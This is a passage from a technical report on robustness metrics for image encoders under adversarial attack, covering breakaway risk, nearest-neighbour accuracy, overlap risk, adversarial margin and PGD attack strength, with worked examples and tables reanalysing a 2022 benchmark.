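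Balcan and colleagues address this by letting the classifier abstain. It returns the class of the nearest training embedding if the distance to that embedding is below a threshold $\tau$, and outputs "don't know" otherwise. At $(0, 100)$, with $\tau = 10$, it would abstain.

To fool this rule, the attacker has to come within $\tau$ of a training example from another class, which a random line seldom does. If the nearest such example is at distance $r$, the directions that pass close enough to it form a narrow cone. For $m$ training examples and embeddings with $n$ coordinates, the probability of an error when the attacker has one random line is at most

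$$m\left(\frac{\tau}{r}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For $\tau = r/2$ and $m = 50{,}000$, this bound exceeds 1 in three dimensions, which makes it uninformative, but it is below one in ten billion in 50 dimensions (own calculation). The geometry that keeps breakaway risk low in high dimensions also makes a random escape unlikely to end near a wrong example.

The experiment shows how much the result depends on well-separated classes. It used a ResNet-18 encoder, trained on CIFAR-10 by self-supervised contrastive learning, whose representations have 512 coordinates. The attacker was simulated with one random line per image. Some versions of the rule first removed training examples that were too close to an example of another class.

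| Classifier on the frozen encoder | Errors under attack | "Don't know" on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100.0% | none |
| Nearest neighbour, threshold 3.0 | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, threshold 2.0 | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| Threshold 3.0, removing examples within 2.7 of another class | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Threshold 3.0, removing examples within 3.0 of another class | 1.2% | 33.4% |

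The linear probe misclassified every image under attack, but only 8.9% without one. The nearest-neighbour rule did much better, but its error rates were far above the tiny values that the formula gives for well-separated data. This is mainly because about 15% of test images had a training example of another class at least as close as any example of their own class, and the rule can misclassify such images even without an attack. Making the rule stricter removed most of the errors, but it also refused to classify up to a third of ordinary images.

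The attacker in this experiment moved embeddings directly, without having to produce an image. This let it move them farther than a real attacker could, but with much less choice of direction. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their model is an abstraction and that no defence works if the attacker can move far in every direction. Their later slides, *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?* (2024), repeat that robustness requires both an option to abstain and an attacker that is not worst-case.

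Real attackers choose their direction to some extent. The targeted attacks in the 2022 benchmark cut the distance to a chosen picture by more than half. A distance threshold helps only if the remaining distance exceeds it.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a more general limit on abstention. Suppose a system accepts clean images and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of a clean one, either abstains or gives the right class. Then one can use it to build a classifier that never abstains and is right for every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of a clean one. Given an attacked image, the new classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an image the system accepts, and returns the class the system gives that image. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within range. Any accepted image it finds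 is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so the returned class is correct.

This search would take far too long to run, but the proof shows that, with unlimited computing time, the option to abstain can at most double the budget a system withstands. Tramèr applied the argument to 14 published detectors of attacked images. For 12 of them, the claimed results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which is a reason to doubt the claims. Balcan and colleagues' guarantee does not conflict with this bound, because their attacker is restricted to random directions, whereas Tramèr's can make any change within the budget.

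Experiments support this. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images, with more weight on directions in which clean images vary little. It flagged every attacked image, while detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none. But when the attacker took the detector into account, the attack evaded it and succeeded as often as before. Borji's attacks make large, visible changes that leave the classifier's answer unchanged, so they have more room to evade detection than an attack with a budget of 0.05. The result is a reason for caution about distance-based detectors, but it does not measure how they would perform against U-PGD.

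The space into which embeddings escape also appears to have some structure. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) attacked several image classifiers and passed the attacked images through CLIP, an encoder trained on pictures and captions. The CLIP embeddings drifted towards a particular region, and moved farther as the attack budget grew. A simple detector that measures the distance to the end of this drift ranked a random attacked image above a random clean one in 89% of cases for PGD, where guessing would give 50%. For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, two attacks that search for very small changes, it did so in only 66% to 67% of cases. The attacks were designed only to fool the classifiers, so the detector would probably perform worse against an attacker who knew about it.

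*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes rules based on the distance to the nearest clean example as the dominant approach in factory inspection. A system compares each patch of a photograph with a bank of patches from normal products, and a large distance to the closest one signals a defect. The paper also considers attacks on these rules and proposes a defence that recovers substantial robustness while losing about 3 points of performance on clean images.

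An adversarial input whose representation lands far from all others is thus harmless only if the system detects this and abstaining is acceptable. A photo search might return no result. A filter that must block forbidden images would have to block any image it can't classify, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service succeeds once it stops returning results.

### Nearest-neighbour accuracy

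Breakaway risk can be so small for a robust encoder that it becomes hard to read, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska also report nearest-neighbour accuracy. This is the share of attacked images whose nearest clean embedding in the reference set is still that of their own original:

$$A = \frac{1}{|D'|} \sum_{x \in D'} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{no } x' \in D,\ x' \neq x, \text{ has } d(f(x'), f(\hat{x})) < d(f(x), f(\hat{x}))\big].$$

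The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Breakaway risk is the average of the shares $s_i$, and nearest-neighbour accuracy is the proportion of attacked images with $s_i = 0$. The risk therefore depends on how many images are closer, while the accuracy depends only on whether any are.

Encoders with the same breakaway risk can have very different nearest-neighbour accuracies. If 1% of the other images are closer to each attacked image than its original is, the breakaway risk is 1% and the accuracy is 0%. If all the other images are closer than the original for one attacked image in 100, and none are for the remaining 99, the risk is still 1% but the accuracy is 99%. A search engine that looks for the original of an altered picture would fail every time with the first encoder and almost never with the second.

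The table shows both measures for the standard encoders, in order of increasing breakaway risk. We calculated the average number of closer images from the breakaway risk and the size of PASS.

| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Closer images, on average | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR v2 | 0.039% | 560 | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 0.120% | 1,730 | 0.0% |
| SimSiam | 0.146% | 2,100 | 0.0% |
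| PixPro | 0.190% | 2,740 | 0.0% |
| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | 0.211% | 3,040 | 0.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 0.230% | 3,310 | 0.0% |
| MAE | 0.238% | 3,430 | 0.0% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.254% | 3,660 | 0.0% |
| AMDIM | 0.414% | 5,960 | 0.1% |

Every breakaway risk in the table is below 0.5%, whereas 50% would mean a complete loss of the original's identity. Yet the clean image nearest to the attacked embedding is almost never the original. For SimCLR v2, the encoder with the lowest risk, an average of about 560 photographs lie closer to the attacked embedding than the original does. They are a tiny share of PASS, but a single closer photograph is enough to make a nearest-neighbour lookup fail.

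Nearest-neighbour accuracy does not separate these encoders. SimCLR v2 and AMDIM have the same accuracy, although they are at opposite ends of the table for breakaway risk. An accuracy of 0.1% means that one of 1,000 attacked images kept its original as its nearest neighbour, and even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3% (own calculation).

Petrov and Kwiatkowska contradict their own tables on two of these values. They write that AMDIM has the worst nearest-neighbour accuracy of the standard self-supervised encoders, but its 0.1% ties for the best. They also write that MAE has the lowest breakaway risk of the standard models, but its value is six times SimCLR v2's.

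Each breakaway risk is estimated from more than a billion comparisons, but these come from only 1,000 attacked images, so a few extreme images could also distort the average. If 39% of PASS images were closer to one attacked image than its original was, that attacked image alone would produce SimCLR v2's whole value of 0.039%. Eight attacked images, each with about half of PASS closer to it than its original, could account for the gap between SimCLR v2 and AMDIM (own calculation). The published averages don't show whether this happened. Reporting the median and a few other percentiles of $s_i$ would show whether it did, without further attacks.

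*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) runs a similar test on newer encoders. It examines whether embeddings can support a watermark, which requires recognising an image after it has been altered. The attacks push the embeddings of matching images apart and pull those of non-matching images together, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. DINOv2 resisted a fixed PGD attack noticeably better than the other encoders. But an attacker could still break every encoder efficiently, and attacks designed for a specific encoder would probably do more damage.

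### How the two measures constrain each other

Although neither measure determines the other, each limits the values that the other can take. Let $N$ be the number of images in the reference set. An attacked image that fails the nearest-neighbour test has at least one closer image among the $N-1$ others, so its share $s_i$ is at least $1/(N-1)$. The failing images make up a share $1-A$ of the sample. Averaging over all attacked images gives $R \ge (1-A)/(N-1)$, or

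$$1 - A \le (N-1)\,R.$$

The share of failing images also has a lower limit: no $s_i$ can exceed 1, so the average cannot exceed that share, and $R \le 1 - A$. In the example where one image in 100 has all the others closer, the share is at this lower limit, since both sides are 1%. In the example where every image has 1% of the others closer, the share is at its upper limit if there are 100 other images, because each failing image has exactly one image closer than its original.

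Published values for two of the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 allow a check on the size of the reference set:

- One version has a breakaway risk of 0.001% and an accuracy of 35.6%. After rounding, the risk could be as high as 0.0015%. The inequality then requires $N - 1 \ge 0.644 / 0.000015$, or about 43,000 other images.
- The other has a risk of 0.000% and an accuracy of 64.4%. A value that rounds to 0.000% lies below 0.0005%, so the inequality requires $N - 1 > 0.356 / 0.000005$, or more than about 71,000 other images.

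The reference set was therefore much larger than the 10,000 images that Petrov and Kwiatkowska sampled for the universal quantile. This agrees with their statement that they compared attacked images with all the rest of PASS. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 1,439,588 images in the third version of PASS. The maintainers had removed 472 images from the first version and 131 from the second that showed people or tattoos, so the original collection had 1,440,191. The difference is too small to affect the calculations here.

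The size also gives a lower bound on the breakaway risk reported as 0.000%. Since 35.6% of attacked images fail the nearest-neighbour test, the risk must be at least 0.000025% (own calculation), and it could be up to about 20 times this minimum.

### The size and contents of the reference set

Nearest-neighbour accuracy falls as the reference set grows, because an added image can displace the original as the nearest neighbour but can never restore it. The expected breakaway risk stays the same because it is an average over random pairs, so extra images only make the estimate more precise.

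Let $p_i$ be the probability that a random new image lies closer to attacked image $i$ than the original image does. With $n$ other images drawn independently, the original remains nearest with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected accuracy is the average of these probabilities, so it falls as $n$ grows, while the expected breakaway risk is the average of the $p_i$ and does not depend on $n$.

Two hypothetical encoders, A and B, have the same breakaway risk of 0.1%. For encoder A, every attacked image has $p_i = 0.1\%$. For encoder B, one attacked image in ten has $p_i = 1\%$ and the others have $p_i = 0$.

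| Other images in the reference set | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90.0% |

The same two encoders look almost equally good with 100 other images, but with 10,000, one looks useless and the other robust.

The same formula shows how strongly the accuracies published by Petrov and Kwiatkowska depend on the size of PASS. For a given breakaway risk $R$, the expected accuracy is lowest when all the $p_i$ are equal, so it is always at least $(1-R)^n$. With 1,000 random PASS images instead of 1.44 million, the expected accuracy under attack would have been at least 68% for SimCLR v2 and at least 1.6% for AMDIM (own calculation). A reference set of that size might therefore have separated encoders that all score close to zero on the full dataset. Accuracy figures mean little without the number of reference images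 and are comparable only if that number is the same.

Both measures depend on the kinds of image in the reference set as well as their number. Suppose an attack moves a one-dimensional embedding from 0 to 2.5. If the other images are varied, with embeddings at $-20$, $-10$, 10 and 20, none of them is closer to the attacked embedding than the original is. If they are all similar to the attacked image, with embeddings at 1, 2, 3 and 4, all of them are closer. Breakaway risk rises from 0% to 100% and nearest-neighbour accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, although the attack and the size of the reference set stay the same.

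For the same reason, values measured on PASS do not apply to a collection of chest X-rays or passport photographs, where the images are much more alike. The displacement under attack may also differ there, so a tester has to run the attacks again on images from the intended use. Neither measure needs labels, so this is practical even with unannotated images.

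## Overlap risk and adversarial margin

Breakaway risk depends only on the change that moves an embedding farthest, so it can miss a change that moves the embedding towards that of one particular image. To measure overlap risk, a tester takes two random images, attacks each so that its embedding moves towards the other's, and compares the positions of the two resulting embeddings.

Let $x$ be a picture of a cat and $x'$ a picture of a dog. The targeted attack on the cat looks for the permitted version whose embedding lies closest to the clean dog's. The result, $\hat{x}^{\to x'}$, is the altered cat. The attack on the dog aims at the clean cat and gives the altered dog, $\hat{x}'^{\to x}$. Two distances from the clean cat then decide the outcome:

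$$A = d\big(f(x), f(\hat{x}'^{\to x})\big), \qquad B = d\big(f(x), f(\hat{x}^{\to x'})\big).$$

$A$ is the distance from the clean cat to the altered dog, and $B$ is the distance from the clean cat to the altered cat. Petrov and Kwiatkowska define overlap risk as

$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}[A < B].$$

A pair counts as an overlap when the altered dog is closer to the clean cat than the altered cat is. "Cat" and "dog" are just names for two random images.

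The estimate is the share of sampled pairs with $A < B$. With the 1,000 pairs in the 2022 benchmark, an estimate near 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±3 percentage points (own calculation).

### Two images on a line

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with the clean cat at 0 and the clean dog at 10, and an attack can move either by up to $r$.

- At $r = 4$, the altered cat reaches 4 and the altered dog reaches 6. Then $A = 6$ and $B = 4$, so the pair does not overlap.
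- At $r = 6$, the altered cat reaches 6 and the altered dog reaches 4. Then $A = 4$ and $B = 6$, so the pair overlaps.

The order changes at $r = 5$, where both pictures can just reach the point 5. When $r$ is larger, the cat's range, from $-r$ to $r$, and the dog's range, from $10 - r$ to $10 + r$, overlap in an interval.

If some embedding is reachable from both $x$ and $x'$, there are permitted changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ with $f(x + \delta) = f(x' + \delta')$. Nothing built on the encoder can then distinguish the two altered pictures. Petrov and Kwiatkowska want to detect this situation.

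Even on a line, impersonation can succeed when overlap risk is low, if one image of a pair is much more stable than the other. Suppose the cat's embedding cannot move and the dog's can move by 9. The altered dog ends at 1, which is 1 from the clean cat and 9 from its own original, so a system that looks up the nearest clean embedding would label it a cat. But $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, so the pair does not count as an overlap. The cat's range is the single point 0 and the dog's starts at 1, so the two ranges do not meet.

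### Where the comparison and the picture part ways

With more than one coordinate, we can no longer use $A < B$ to check whether the two reachable regions meet, because it can be true when they are well apart and false when they touch.

As an example of a false alarm, suppose the clean cat is at $(0, 0)$, the clean dog is at $(1, 0)$, and an attack can move either embedding by up to 1 both ways along a line with direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The reachable regions are then parallel segments on lines 0.6 apart, so they never meet.

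The point on the cat's segment closest to the clean dog is $(0.64, 0.48)$, which is 0.8 from the clean cat. The point on the dog's segment closest to the clean cat is $(0.36, -0.48)$, which is 0.6 from the clean cat. So $A = 0.6$ and $B = 0.8$, and the pair counts as an overlap.

The test can miss an overlap. Suppose the clean embeddings stay where they are, but the cat's reachable region is the segment from $(0, 0)$ to $(0.5, 2)$ and the dog's is the segment from $(1, 0)$ to the same point. Both pictures can now reach $(0.5, 2)$. The targeted attacks do not move them there, because that point is about 2.06 from either clean embedding, while the clean embeddings are only 1 apart. The altered cat stops at about $(0.06, 0.24)$ and the altered dog at about $(0.94, 0.24)$. This gives $A \approx 0.97$ and $B \approx 0.24$, so the pair does not count as an overlap.

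The miss arises because each attack aims at the other picture's clean embedding, not at a meeting point. A more direct test would alter both pictures at once and minimise the distance between the two altered embeddings:

$$\min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x,\varepsilon),\ \tilde{x}' \in B(x',\varepsilon)} d(f(\tilde{x}), f(\tilde{x}')).$$

A numerical search rarely brings this distance to exactly zero, so the tester would have to choose how small a distance counts as a meeting. Comparing $A$ with $B$ avoids that choice.

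How serious the two errors are depends on the system. In the miss, no classifier can be right about both pictures once each has moved to $(0.5, 2)$, but an attacker has to alter both pictures to exploit this. An attacker who submits one picture to a database and later presents another for comparison could do so, but not one who has to match a picture already on file.

The alarm is false for a linear probe, because a boundary midway between the parallel segments puts every permitted version of both pictures on the correct side. But it is a real problem for a matching system that stores the clean cat's embedding and accepts any picture within a distance $\tau$ of it. To accept every permitted version of the cat, the system needs a $\tau$ of at least 1, and it then also accepts the altered dog at distance 0.6. Whenever $A < B$, no threshold accepts the altered cat and rejects the altered dog.

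The reverse does not hold, because $B$ belongs to the version of the cat closest to the dog, and other versions may lie farther from the original. In the miss, a threshold that accepts every version of the cat must be at least 2.06, so it also accepts the altered dog at 0.97. A better comparison for assessing a matching system is between $A$ and the cat's displacement under an untargeted attack, rather than between $A$ and $B$.

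### The order of the pair matters

Both distances start from the clean cat. Measuring from the clean dog can give a different verdict on the same pair.

Suppose the clean cat's embedding is at $(0, 0)$ and the clean dog's is at $(10, 0)$. The cat's embedding can move freely along the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, while the dog's can move by at most 4, straight towards the cat's or away from it. The altered cat's embedding is at $(6.4, 4.8)$ and the altered dog's is at $(6, 0)$.

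| Measured from | Distance to altered cat | Distance to altered dog | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 8 | 6 | yes |
| Clean dog | 6 | 4 | no |

The clean cat is closer to the altered dog than to the altered cat, so the pair overlaps. The clean dog is also closer to the altered dog, which is the correct order.

The order of the images in a pair does not bias an encoder's overlap risk, since random pairs come in either order with equal probability, but it can change the result for a single pair. A tester who wants to know which images are easy to confuse should compute the result for both orders, which requires two more distances per pair and no further attacks.

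### The adversarial margin

Overlap risk treats a pair with $A = 3.9$ and $B = 4$ like a pair with $A = 0$ and $B = 10$. The adversarial margin keeps the size of the difference and divides it by the distance between the clean embeddings, $c = d(f(x), f(x'))$:

$$m = \frac{A - B}{c}.$$

The margin is negative exactly when the pair overlaps, so overlap risk is the probability of a negative margin. Dividing by $c$ removes the encoder's scale. On the line, the margin is $0.2$ at $r = 4$ and $-0.2$ at $r = 6$. The parallel segments give $-0.2$. The segments that meet at $(0.5, 2)$ give about $0.73$, the largest margin of these examples, even though the two pictures can become indistinguishable in that case.

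Let $P$ be the distance from the altered cat to the clean dog. An exact attack never increases the distance to its target, because leaving the picture unchanged is always permitted. So $P \le c$ and $A \le c$. If $d$ is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, the margin lies between $-2$ and $1$:

1. Since $A \le c$ and $B \ge 0$, the margin is at most $1$. It reaches this value when neither embedding moves.
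2. By the triangle inequality, $B \le c + P \le 2c$. Since $A \ge 0$, the margin is at least $-2$.

Values near $-2$ are unusual. To produce one on the line, the altered cat would have to jump from 0 past the dog to 20, ending no closer to the dog than before, while the altered dog landed exactly on the clean cat. If both attacks just reach their targets, then $A = 0$ and $B = c$, so the margin is $-1$.

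The relative quantiles, which measure the share of the original distance that each attack leaves, give a tighter upper limit. For the attack on the cat the relative quantile is $\rho(x,x') = P/c$, and for the attack on the dog it is $\rho(x',x) = A/c$. The route from the clean cat to the clean dog by way of the altered cat cannot be shorter than the direct one, so $B + P \ge c$. Therefore

$$m = \frac{A - B}{c} \le \frac{A + P - c}{c} = \rho(x',x) + \rho(x,x') - 1.$$

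If each attack leaves less than half of the distance, the right-hand side is negative and the pair is certain to overlap. Longer attacks that lower the relative quantiles therefore also lower a pair's maximum possible margin.

The gap between the limit and the actual margin is $(B + P - c)/c$. This is the detour, the extra length of the route through the altered cat compared with the direct route, as a share of the clean distance. In the example with the two verdicts, both relative quantiles are 0.6, so the limit is 0.2 measured from either picture. The dog moves straight along the line between the two pictures, so the margin measured from the dog is exactly 0.2. The cat makes a detour of 0.4, so the margin measured from the cat is $-0.2$.

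These limits fail for some of the distances that the definitions allow. With squared distance, the line example at $r = 4$ has $A = 36$, $B = 16$, $P = 36$ and $c = 100$. The margin is still 0.2, but the two relative quantiles add up to only 0.72, so the supposed limit is $-0.28$. The limits also fail for cosine distance, defined as one minus cosine similarity, because for embeddings of length 1 it is half the squared Euclidean distance. Squaring never changes which of two distances is smaller, so for given altered pictures it can change the size of the margin but not its sign.

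### The 2022 values

The table lists the published results for the seven ResNet-50 encoders in order of overlap risk. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the limit when the median relative quantile is used for both attacks. The limit holds for every pair but not necessarily for medians, so the column is only a rough check.

| Encoder | Overlap risk | Median margin | Median relative quantile, 10 steps | Limit from the quantiles |
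|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMDIM | 34.3% | 2.7% | 70.3% | 40.5% |
| PixPro | 39.7% | 4.1% | 67.9% | 35.8% |
| SimSiam | 40.7% | 1.6% | 65.9% | 31.9% |
| SimCLR v2 | 45.6% | 1.2% | 65.8% | 31.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 91.8% | −16.5% | 52.1% | 4.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | 92.5% | −18.6% | 52.7% | 5.4% |
| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | 93.5% | −27.2% | 46.5% | −7.0% |

Four of the seven encoders have an overlap risk between 34% and 46%, and the other three have one above 90%. With 1,000 pairs, the overlap risks of the worse three are too close to tell those encoders apart, but their median margins differ by more than 10 points.

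The size of the median adds information to the overlap risk, but its sign does not, because a median below zero only means that more than half of the pairs overlap.

The two transformer encoders from the appendix do not fall into either group. MAE has an overlap risk of 19.8% and a median margin of 11.1%, the best values of any encoder without adversarial fine-tuning. The corresponding values for MoCo v3 are 62.8% and −3.4%.

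Adversarial fine-tuning improved both measures. The three fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 had no overlaps among 1,000 pairs, so they could not be ranked by overlap risk, but their median margins differed: 61.5% after training with targeted attacks, 67.5% with untargeted attacks and 76.0% with attacks on the contrastive loss. For MoCo v3, fine-tuning reduced the overlap risk to between 4.4% and 9.6% and raised the median margin to between 18.0% and 26.6%.

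All seven medians in the table are 20 to 38 points below the limit. This gap suggests that the altered embeddings moved far off the straight line to their targets. If AMDIM's embeddings had moved along that line and stopped with 70% of the distance left, the typical margin would have been about 40% and few pairs would have overlapped. The overlaps of the four better encoders therefore depend heavily on sideways movement, as in the example with parallel segments, and do not show that the reachable regions meet. For the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2, the gap is only 7 to 13 points (own calculation).

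Part of the sideways movement probably comes from U-PGD's random start, which can change a pixel value five times as much as the ten steps that follow. Because its direction is random, the start can move the embedding sideways, and the ten short steps may not bring it back.

A better attack can therefore remove an overlap as well as create one. If the clean cat is at $(0, 0)$, the clean dog at $(10, 0)$ and the altered dog at $(7, 0)$, then $A = 7$. A weak attack might leave the altered cat at $(5, 7)$, which gives $B \approx 8.6$, so the pair overlaps. A better attack might bring the altered cat closer to its target, to $(5, 0)$, which gives $B = 5$, so the pair no longer overlaps. A short attack can only understate the largest displacement, but it can either overstate or understate overlap risk.

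*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* reports a related test on newer encoders. It used Copydays, a set of photographs with heavily edited copies, and measured how often a photograph and its copy got a higher similarity than two unrelated photographs. Without an attack, this happened 99.0% of the time for the best version of DINOv2 and 98.6% for the best version of SSCD, an encoder made for detecting copies. A 20-step attack with a budget of 4/255, less than a third of the 2022 budget, reduced SSCD's figure to 5.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so under attack SSCD nearly always gave the unrelated photographs the higher similarity.

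That attack also pushed matching photographs apart, so the percentages are not comparable with those in the table. Confusion between different images has already affected a real product. In 2021 Apple's devices carried NeuralHash, an encoder meant to recognise known images of child abuse, and attacks that made unrelated images match soon appeared.

### Fewer overlaps, smaller median

AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk in the table, but PixPro has the larger median margin. The 5.4-point difference in overlap risk is about two and a half times its standard error, assuming independent samples (own calculation), so it is probably not just chance.

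AMDIM can have both a lower overlap risk and a lower median margin than PixPro because the two metrics describe different points of the same distribution. Overlap risk is the share of pairs with a margin below zero, and the median is the value that half of the pairs fall below. For AMDIM, 34.3% of margins are below zero and 50% are below 2.7%, so 15.7% of pairs lie between zero and the median. For PixPro, only about 10.4% of pairs lie between zero and its median of 4.1% (own calculation). AMDIM therefore has more pairs with small positive margins.

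If every margin fell by 3 points, more than half of AMDIM's pairs would overlap, while PixPro's overlap risk would still be below 50%. So although AMDIM has fewer overlaps than PixPro under this attack, it could have more under a slightly stronger attack.

Neither number describes how bad the overlaps are. Three invented encoders, each tested on five pairs, show this:

| Encoder | Margins of the five pairs | Overlap risk | Median margin |
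|---|---|---|---|
| U | −50%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 20% | 3% |
| V | −2%, −1%, 5%, 6%, 7% | 40% | 5% |
| W | −2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 20% | 3% |

U has fewer overlaps and a smaller median than V, just as AMDIM does compared with PixPro. U and W have identical scores, but W's only overlapping pair has a margin just below zero, while U has one with a margin far below zero. The published figures do not show whether AMDIM is more like U or W. The margins of its 343 overlapping pairs could all be just below zero or close to −100%.

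### What the median hides

Pairs whose clean embeddings are close together probably have the worst margins. On the line with $r = 4$, a pair 40 apart has a margin of 0.8, a pair 10 apart has 0.2, and a pair 5 apart has −0.6. Such pairs are rare in PASS and hardly affect the median, but they would be common among passport photographs.

An attacker can also choose the target instead of taking a random pair. Suppose an altered picture needs to overlap with at least one of five stored pictures. At AMDIM's overlap risk of 34.3%, the chance of this would be about 88% if the five results were independent (own calculation). They are not fully independent, since the same picture takes part in all five, but being able to choose the target clearly helps the attacker.

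*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports the lower end of a similar margin for encoders of microscope images of tissue. These encoders pick up differences in staining and scanning between hospitals, which can outweigh the biology. For each image, the paper takes the average distance to the five nearest images with different biology from the same hospital, subtracts the average distance to the five nearest with the same biology from another hospital, and divides by the sum of the two averages. The margin is negative when the hospital affects the distances more than the biology does. Unlike the adversarial margin, it needs labels and involves no attack, but both are signed differences of distances that do not depend on the encoder's scale.

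They tested 20 such encoders on 20,400 images of lymph-node tissue, labelled as tumour or normal. Four of them illustrate how the summaries come apart:

| Encoder | Median margin | Share of margins at or below zero | Mean of the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 |

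Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but CONCH has nearly twice the share of failures, and its results on the worst images are much worse. As with AMDIM and PixPro, H-optimus-1 has fewer failures than Midnight-12k but a smaller median. The lowest tenth is also known for these two models, and it is much better for H-optimus-1.

An encoder that fails less often can still fail more severely. Another encoder, H-optimus-0, fails on 31.5% of images, more than CONCH, but the mean of its lowest tenth is −0.15, compared with −0.20 for CONCH. The lowest tenth therefore has to be reported separately. This would require no extra measurements for adversarial margins either, because the tester has already computed the margin of every pair.

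*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues more generally for keeping severity and coverage separate instead of combining them in a single score. Coverage is how widely failures occur, which overlap risk measures for pairs of images. In that paper, a failure is more severe if a smaller perturbation can cause it, so severity differs from the depth of a negative margin. To measure severity for overlaps, a tester would repeat the attacks with smaller budgets and record the smallest budget at which each pair overlaps.

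Even the full distribution of margins may not be enough to predict the effect of a longer attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, studied the margins of linear classifiers on 42 frozen encoders. Their margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so it needs labels. The success rate under attack depends only on the sign of this margin, just as overlap risk depends only on the sign of the adversarial margin. An image that survives a short attack fails under a longer one exactly when the further drop in its margin is at least as large as the margin left after the short attack.

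That additional loss varies a great deal. Huang and colleagues compared images for which a 10-step attack had reduced the margin by about as much as the derivative predicted. In one group of these images, from the encoder DeiT3, 91.7% survived a 200-step attack when a single step had already achieved nearly all of that reduction, but only 33.3% did when the single step had fallen well short. Across the 42 encoders, the survival rate after 10 steps had practically no rank correlation (−0.006) with the drop in survival between 10 and 200 steps. The overlap risks and adversarial margins reported in 2022 also come from 10-step attacks.

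## How attack strength changes the scores, and what certificates add

The definitions of breakaway risk, overlap risk and adversarial margin all refer to the best possible attack within the budget, but every published value is based on the attacks that one particular search found. Petrov and Kwiatkowska ran short searches, with 25 steps of 0.001 for breakaway risk and 10 for overlap risk.

### How far a pixel can travel

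At a budget of 0.05, the random start places each pixel value within 0.05 of the original. A value that starts at one end of this range may have to move 0.1 to reach the other end, where it helps the attack most, and that takes 100 steps of 0.001.

Suppose the gradient for a pixel value keeps the same sign throughout. After $k$ steps of size $\alpha$, the value has moved $k\alpha$ towards the useful end, unless it arrived earlier. Averaged over random starts, its change from the original in the useful direction is

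$$k\alpha\left(1 - \frac{k\alpha}{4\varepsilon}\right) \quad \text{for } k\alpha \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The table applies this to a step size of 0.001, ignoring the limits at black and white (own calculation).

| Steps | Values that reach the useful end, budget 0.05 | Average useful change, budget 0.05 | Average useful change, budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.0095 | 0.0098 |
| 25 | 25% | 0.022 | 0.023 |
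| 50 | 50% | 0.038 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.050 | 0.075 |
| 200 | 100% | 0.050 | 0.100 |

Even under this favourable assumption, neither search used half of the budget.

The published distances show that the searches had not converged for any encoder in the benchmark by 50 steps. For MoCo v2, targeted attacks left a median of 52.1% of the distance after 10 steps, 29.3% after 30 and 20.5% after 50. SimSiam's figure fell by 16 percentage points between 30 and 50 steps.

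For the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2, 25 steps is an especially poor stopping point. In the version trained with targeted attacks, the median universal quantile was only 9.8% after 30 steps but 75.4% after 50, so its breakaway risk of 0.049% comes from a search that stopped before most embeddings had moved far. Moving an embedding further in the same direction can add breakaways but not remove them, because the displacement's component towards every other image grows in proportion. However, a longer search may also change the direction, so the risk after 50 steps is unknown.

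*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses a much larger step, a quarter of the budget compared with a fiftieth in the 2022 benchmark, and reports that fooling an ImageNet classifier takes a median of three steps. Fooling a classifier only requires crossing a boundary, so a search for the largest displacement should run for longer.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD with a step of 0.01 did less damage than single-step FGSM on two cybersecurity datasets. PGD became stronger as the step size grew, and overtook FGSM at about 0.05. The paper recommends setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. It attributes PGD's weakness at small steps to the way its tabular data were scaled, but an attack on images is also weakened if its steps add up to less than the distance it has to cover. With a random start, that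 distance is up to twice the budget, so a 10-step attack with a budget of 0.05 needs steps of 0.01, ten times the size used in 2022. Petrov and Kwiatkowska did use steps of 0.01 for the example pictures of impersonation in their appendix.

### A larger budget, a weaker attack

For all seven standard ResNet-50 encoders, the published targeted attacks ended farther from their targets with a budget of 0.10 than with 0.05. This can't happen with an exact attack. The table gives the median share of the distance to the target that remained after the attack.

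| Encoder | 10 steps, budget 0.05 | 10 steps, budget 0.10 | 50 steps, budget 0.05 | 50 steps, budget 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
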